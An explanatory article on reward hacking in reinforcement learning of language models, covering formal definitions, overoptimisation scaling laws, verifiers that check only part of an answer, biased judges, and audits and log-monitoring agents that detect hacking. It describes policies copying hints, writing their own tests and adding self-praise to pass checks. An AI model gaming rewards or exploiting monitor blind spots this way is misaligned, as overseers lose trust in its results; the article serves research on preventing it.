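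$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy reward and make the results worse.

In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less. Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes safe, however. If the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, no set of rooms earns more proxy reward than a set with a higher true value.

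But this holds only if the robot cleans the same rooms every day. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic every day, while a second cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days out of ten. Under the more generous proxy, the first robot earns 1 point a day and the second earns an average of 0.9, although the second cleans almost twice as many rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Language models sample their outputs at random, so practically every proxy for an open-ended task is hackable in this sense.

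The definition requires only that a harmful switch exist, though training may never make it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers it too restrictive and argues for a threshold on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting definition formally. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

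A training run can meet one definition but not the other. If quality rises from 40 to 60 and then falls to 50 while the proxy keeps rising, the run includes a harmful switch but still ends with higher quality than it started with.

### Why training finds the errors

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

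$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of output $y$ for prompt $x$. The bias $b$ is what the judge adds for features that don't make the output better, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Suppose that a judge has a bias towards safety warnings and scores four answers, with invented numbers:

| Answer | Quality | Bias | Noise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | −1 | 6 |
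| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 3 | +1 | 9 |

D, the worst answer, gets the highest reward. The four answers have an average bias of 1 and average noise of 0, but D has a bias of 3 and noise of 1. An output with a high total tends to be high on each part of the sum, so selecting for the total also selects for errors that raise it. If the judge scored the answers many times, the noise would average out, but D would still come first with an average of 8.

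Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect for a simple case. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If an output's reward is above average by some amount, its quality is on average above average by that amount times

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

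If the variance of quality is four times that of the error, 80% of a high score's lead over the average reflects better quality, compared with half if the variances are equal. That share could fall during training, because a policy that writes only competent answers leaves little variation in quality for the judge to detect.

In this simple case, quality still rises whenever the reward does, just by less, so a fall in quality needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy starts to write outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may give high scores to extremely long ones, even though extra length stops helping at some point. Padding can also earn reward in answers that aren't extremely long, because informative answers tend to be long and the reward model may learn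 to reward length itself.

### Choosing the best of n samples

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between pairs of outputs, then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

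The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This changes no weights, but the outputs that the program keeps differ from typical ones. Their KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

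where $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation holds it back. The starting policy has a score of 0. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the curve looks like this:

| $d$ | Samples needed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 7 | more than $10^{21}$ | 2.1 |
| 10 | more than $10^{43}$ | 0 |

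Quality peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and returns to its starting level when $d$ is 10. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

These values make the arithmetic easy, but nobody could draw 200 billion samples for every prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 samples, which gives a $d$ of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, so the larger experiment tested its predictions.

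For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ sampling does for the same improvement, so the KL distance at which optimisation becomes harmful may differ between the two methods. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so a policy could be optimised further against them before its quality fell. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's.

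The gold model is a stand-in for human raters, so these curves leave out any difference between its scores and what people want. But Stiennon and colleagues had already found a similar rise and fall with human raters, so the shape is not just a product of the artificial setup.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curve to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement learning curve fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

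Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

They reason that optimisation is like picking the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution improves only as the square root of $\log N$, and $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ outputs. Once the policy's distance $K$ from its starting point exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further brings no real improvement and risks over-optimisation.

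Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest dataset is 500 times the size of the smallest, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ is only 40% higher. Adding preference data is therefore an inefficient way to make stronger optimisation safe. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted existing outputs and did not train a policy.

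### A verifier that checks two digits out of twelve

Quality can collapse even when the reward comes from an exact rule instead of a reward model's imprecise scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* demonstrates this with a task in which a model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 122112 becomes 12 21 21 12 12 21. The verifier checks only the last pair. Each prompt also includes a hint with a correct last pair but earlier mistakes, such as 11 21 22 12 12 21. A model that copies the hint passes the check with a wrong answer.

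The researchers first fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with the wrong ending. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty. These are the average results on new inputs over five runs:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of those that pass | 56.2% | 97.8% |

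A correct answer and a copied hint earn the same reward, so it is not obvious why one should displace the other. In the simplified version of GRPO that Mroueh analysed, the proportions among passing outputs stay the same, so correctness here would have risen to about 44%. But in that analysis, each output's probability can change separately. In a real network, all outputs depend on the same weights, so making one more probable also changes the probabilities of others.

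The paper derives a condition for when the share of hacks, meaning wrong answers that pass, will grow:

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

Each $\bar{s}$ is the direction of weight change that makes one kind of output more probable. $H$ stands for hacks, $G$ for correct answers and $N$ for answers that fail, and $q$ is the share of hacks among passing answers. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over failing ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so hacks can become self-reinforcing. Copying the hint probably has an advantage because the same behaviour works for every prompt, while a correct answer requires six replacements.

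The initial share of hacks among passing outputs also matters. In a simpler simulation where two thirds of outputs passed at first, correctness rose when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the start when it was 50%.

The language-model experiment is artificial because the researchers wrote the misleading hints and taught the model to copy them. Each run used only 320 sampled answers, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy that has begun to exploit a flaw can come to rely on it, but not how common such flaws are.

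The paper also proves that a monitor cannot detect the problem from the training data alone. A complete record of the prompts, outputs, verdicts and updates would be identical whether or not copied hints counted as correct, because the verifier passes them either way. The monitor needs some other source of information about correctness to tell whether the policy is improving or hacking.

### A judge with a known bias

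Real judges have many biases at once, and the true quality of an open-ended answer is usually unknown. To study one bias at a time, Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL, which adds a known bias to a judge. The reward is

$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases that wish the reader well, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instructions and on health questions, with one bias in each run. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

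To find the step at which hacking began, they tracked two quantities:

1. The average gap between the biased and clean rewards. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.25 means that half the answers have the feature.
2. The share of high-scoring answers that have the feature.

They smoothed both series and found the first step at which both exceeded a threshold. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset. The earliest and latest results give a range of uncertainty.

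Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. The timing seems to depend on whether the feature was more common in good answers early in training, which Wang and colleagues measured with an odds ratio. If a third of good answers and a fifth of bad ones have a feature, the odds are 0.5 and 0.25, so the ratio is 2. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in bad answers.

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset |
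|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Training makes good answers, and the features they contain, more probable. A biased feature that often appears in good answers therefore becomes more common even before its own bonus has much effect, and the policy then samples it often enough to learn from the bonus. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so learning to write better answers discouraged it. This pattern is plausible but rests on only six runs, although it also held with larger and smaller bonuses.

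Once hacking had begun, it spread more slowly when the feature was harder to produce. When asked directly, the untrained model used the required format correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format spread much more slowly during training.

#### Damage that a general benchmark missed

Wang and colleagues compared the models trained on instructions on IFBench, which tests similar instructions, and on the more general Arena-Hard:

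| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Clean reward | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model trained with a bonus for self-praise got worse on IFBench than any other, but it had the highest Arena-Hard score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores for some of the same features that the policy learned to exploit. Arena-Hard is also a general benchmark and contains few of the tasks on which the model got worse. Some of the damage still showed up there, since self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.3 to 8.5 when the model had trained on health questions.

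The health results also show why the definition of hacking matters. The model trained with a bonus for particular words scored 44.4 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for the model trained with the clean reward and 42.8 for the untrained model. A developer who compared the bonus-trained model only with the untrained one would have seen an improvement.

### KL penalties and early stopping

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A KL penalty made training settle closer to that point but did not raise the gold score at any given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

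Even a simple penalty for moving away from the starting model can make a large difference, as Tülu 3's meaningless replies under a weak penalty showed. The main difficulty is finding the right strength. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write positive film reviews. Without a penalty, the model earned nearly the maximum reward for text that a judge found almost completely unnatural. A penalty strength of 0.1 gave the best reviews, while 0.3 brought the rewards closest to those of human reviews. Finding these values required a series of separate training runs. A penalty also offers little protection if the starting model already hacks the reward often, because staying close to that model preserves the problem.

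Early stopping needs no extra training, but developers can't tell from the proxy reward when to stop. With rubrics, the self-internalisation gap can serve as a warning, but it doesn't detect faults that the rubric omits.

DeepSeek decided in advance how long to train on preference rewards, using them only in the last 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes using no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because the researchers had seen such models get hacked in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. For helpfulness, they balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the reward model's training data so that it would not just learn to prefer longer ones. These precautions take little effort, but the 400-step limit comes from one company's experience with its own reward models and may not suit others.

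Developers can also update the reward model during training, but each round requires new human preference judgements. If the reinforcement learning curve restarted with each update, $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality, so four rounds would add about $1.4\,\beta d$. Gao and colleagues derived this from assumptions they did not test.

### Aiming for the score of a good example

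Rita and colleagues changed the target instead of limiting how far the policy can move. Their method gives the policy the highest reward when its output gets the same score as a human demonstration:

$$R(x,y) = -\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

where $y_d$ is the demonstration for prompt $x$. If the demonstration scores 4, outputs that score 3, 4 and 9 get rewards of −1, 0 and −25. An output that exploits the reward model to get an extreme score therefore does worst.

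On film reviews, the method produced text about as natural as imitation did and was more successful at making the reviews positive. On summaries, matching a single score was not enough:

| Training | Reward model's score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Ordinary reward, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 |
| Matching the score | 4.17 | 138 |
| Matching the score and the length | 4.23 | 39 |

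The policy matched the demonstrations' average score, but its summaries were more than three times as long. It produced summaries of the right length only when Rita and colleagues made length a second target. Summarisation is also a weak test of protection against hacking, because training on the ordinary reward had not caused obvious over-optimisation, and a judge rated the resulting summaries highly for accuracy and naturalness.

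The method avoids searching for the right KL penalty, but it requires a demonstration for every training prompt. It also removes the incentive to outscore the demonstrations, even when a higher score would reflect a real improvement. A poor output with a large bias could still match the target score.

### Auditing some of the answers

A stronger verifier can provide information about correctness that the ordinary one lacks, but checking every answer with it may be impractical. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests a correction that uses the stronger verifier to audit only some answers. After each update, the correction moves the weights away from the hacks found in the audits, leaving out the part of this movement that would change the overall pass rate. Any fall in hacks therefore has to come with an equal rise in correct answers.

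The paper proves that this works at a given moment in training if several conditions hold:

- The ordinary verifier never rejects a correct answer.
- The probabilities of correct answers and hacks are both above zero and change smoothly with the weights.
- The audits cover every hack that the policy can produce.
- The correction is stronger than the push towards hacks from the ordinary reward.

The theorem also assumes exact and infinitely small updates. A further result bounds the share of hacks over time if the correction stays strong enough throughout training.

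Real training does not meet all of these conditions, but the correction still worked on the digit task. Auditing every passing answer raised correctness from 30.5% to 97.2% and took about 293 audits per run. Auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2% and took 72 audits. A simpler correction that did not protect the pass rate ended up just as accurate but improved more slowly at first.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that random audits did not always work. In one task, a model solved programming problems and could pass by writing its own test function. The strong verifier ran the real tests. About a quarter of the starting model's answers were hacks, and the researchers audited up to a third of the passing answers in each batch.

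GRPO gives the rarer outcome the larger advantage, so a hack does the most harm when few other answers in its group pass. A hack that is the only pass among four answers gets an advantage of +1.73.

The penalty matters too. If an audit catches this hack and changes its reward from 1 to 0, all four rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. If the reward becomes −1, the hack's advantage becomes −1.73, and training pushes the policy away from it as strongly as it would have pushed towards it. Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing answers, each with this kind of penalty:

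| Audits | Hacks in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random answers | 46% to 56% |
| Random groups | 36% to 52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Close to zero |

The targeted audits also needed only about half as many checks as the random ones, because fewer answers passed once hacking declined. Giving a caught hack the same reward as a failure, with no further penalty, left hacks at 46%, even with targeted audits. Checking a fifth of passing answers was enough, but checking a tenth was not.

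Random audits probably succeeded on the digit task because each correction was at least as large as the ordinary update, even when the audits had found few hacks. Li and colleagues also got random audits to suppress hacking on their second task, arithmetic puzzles, by enlarging the corrections, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with targeted audits.

In both papers, the strong verifier was cheap to run and almost always right. For a summary or a medical answer, the auditor might be an expert, but experts are expensive and may disagree with each other. The auditor could also be a better judge using the same rubric, which would catch criteria that the cheaper judge wrongly marked as met but would miss false claims that no criterion covers. Li and colleagues expect that training against an auditor with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind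 spots.

### Looking for hacking in training logs

Developers already save the policy's outputs and their scores, so searching these logs for signs of reward hacking takes relatively little extra work. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to do this. It can read the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, suggests a feature that might be earning undeserved reward, tracks how common it is over time, and narrows down when it began to spread.

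The best version detected hacking in all six CHERRL runs and dated it with an average error of 20 steps. General coding agents also detected all six, but their average errors were between 33 and 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that evaluated each training step separately missed three of the six. A single answer with a little self-praise may look harmless, and the problem becomes clear only when such answers become more common.

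This does not contradict the proof that training records cannot reveal hacking. The proof assumes that a monitor has no knowledge of what makes an answer good, but the agent has such knowledge and can recognise, for example, that praise for an answer does not improve it.

The test was also fairly easy, because each run had one planted bias. All six runs contained hacking, so they do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Many real changes are harder to judge than self-praise. If a policy starts adding more safety warnings to its medical answers, the warnings could be useful advice or padding that raises the rubric score, and an agent with the same preferences as the judge might not flag the padding.
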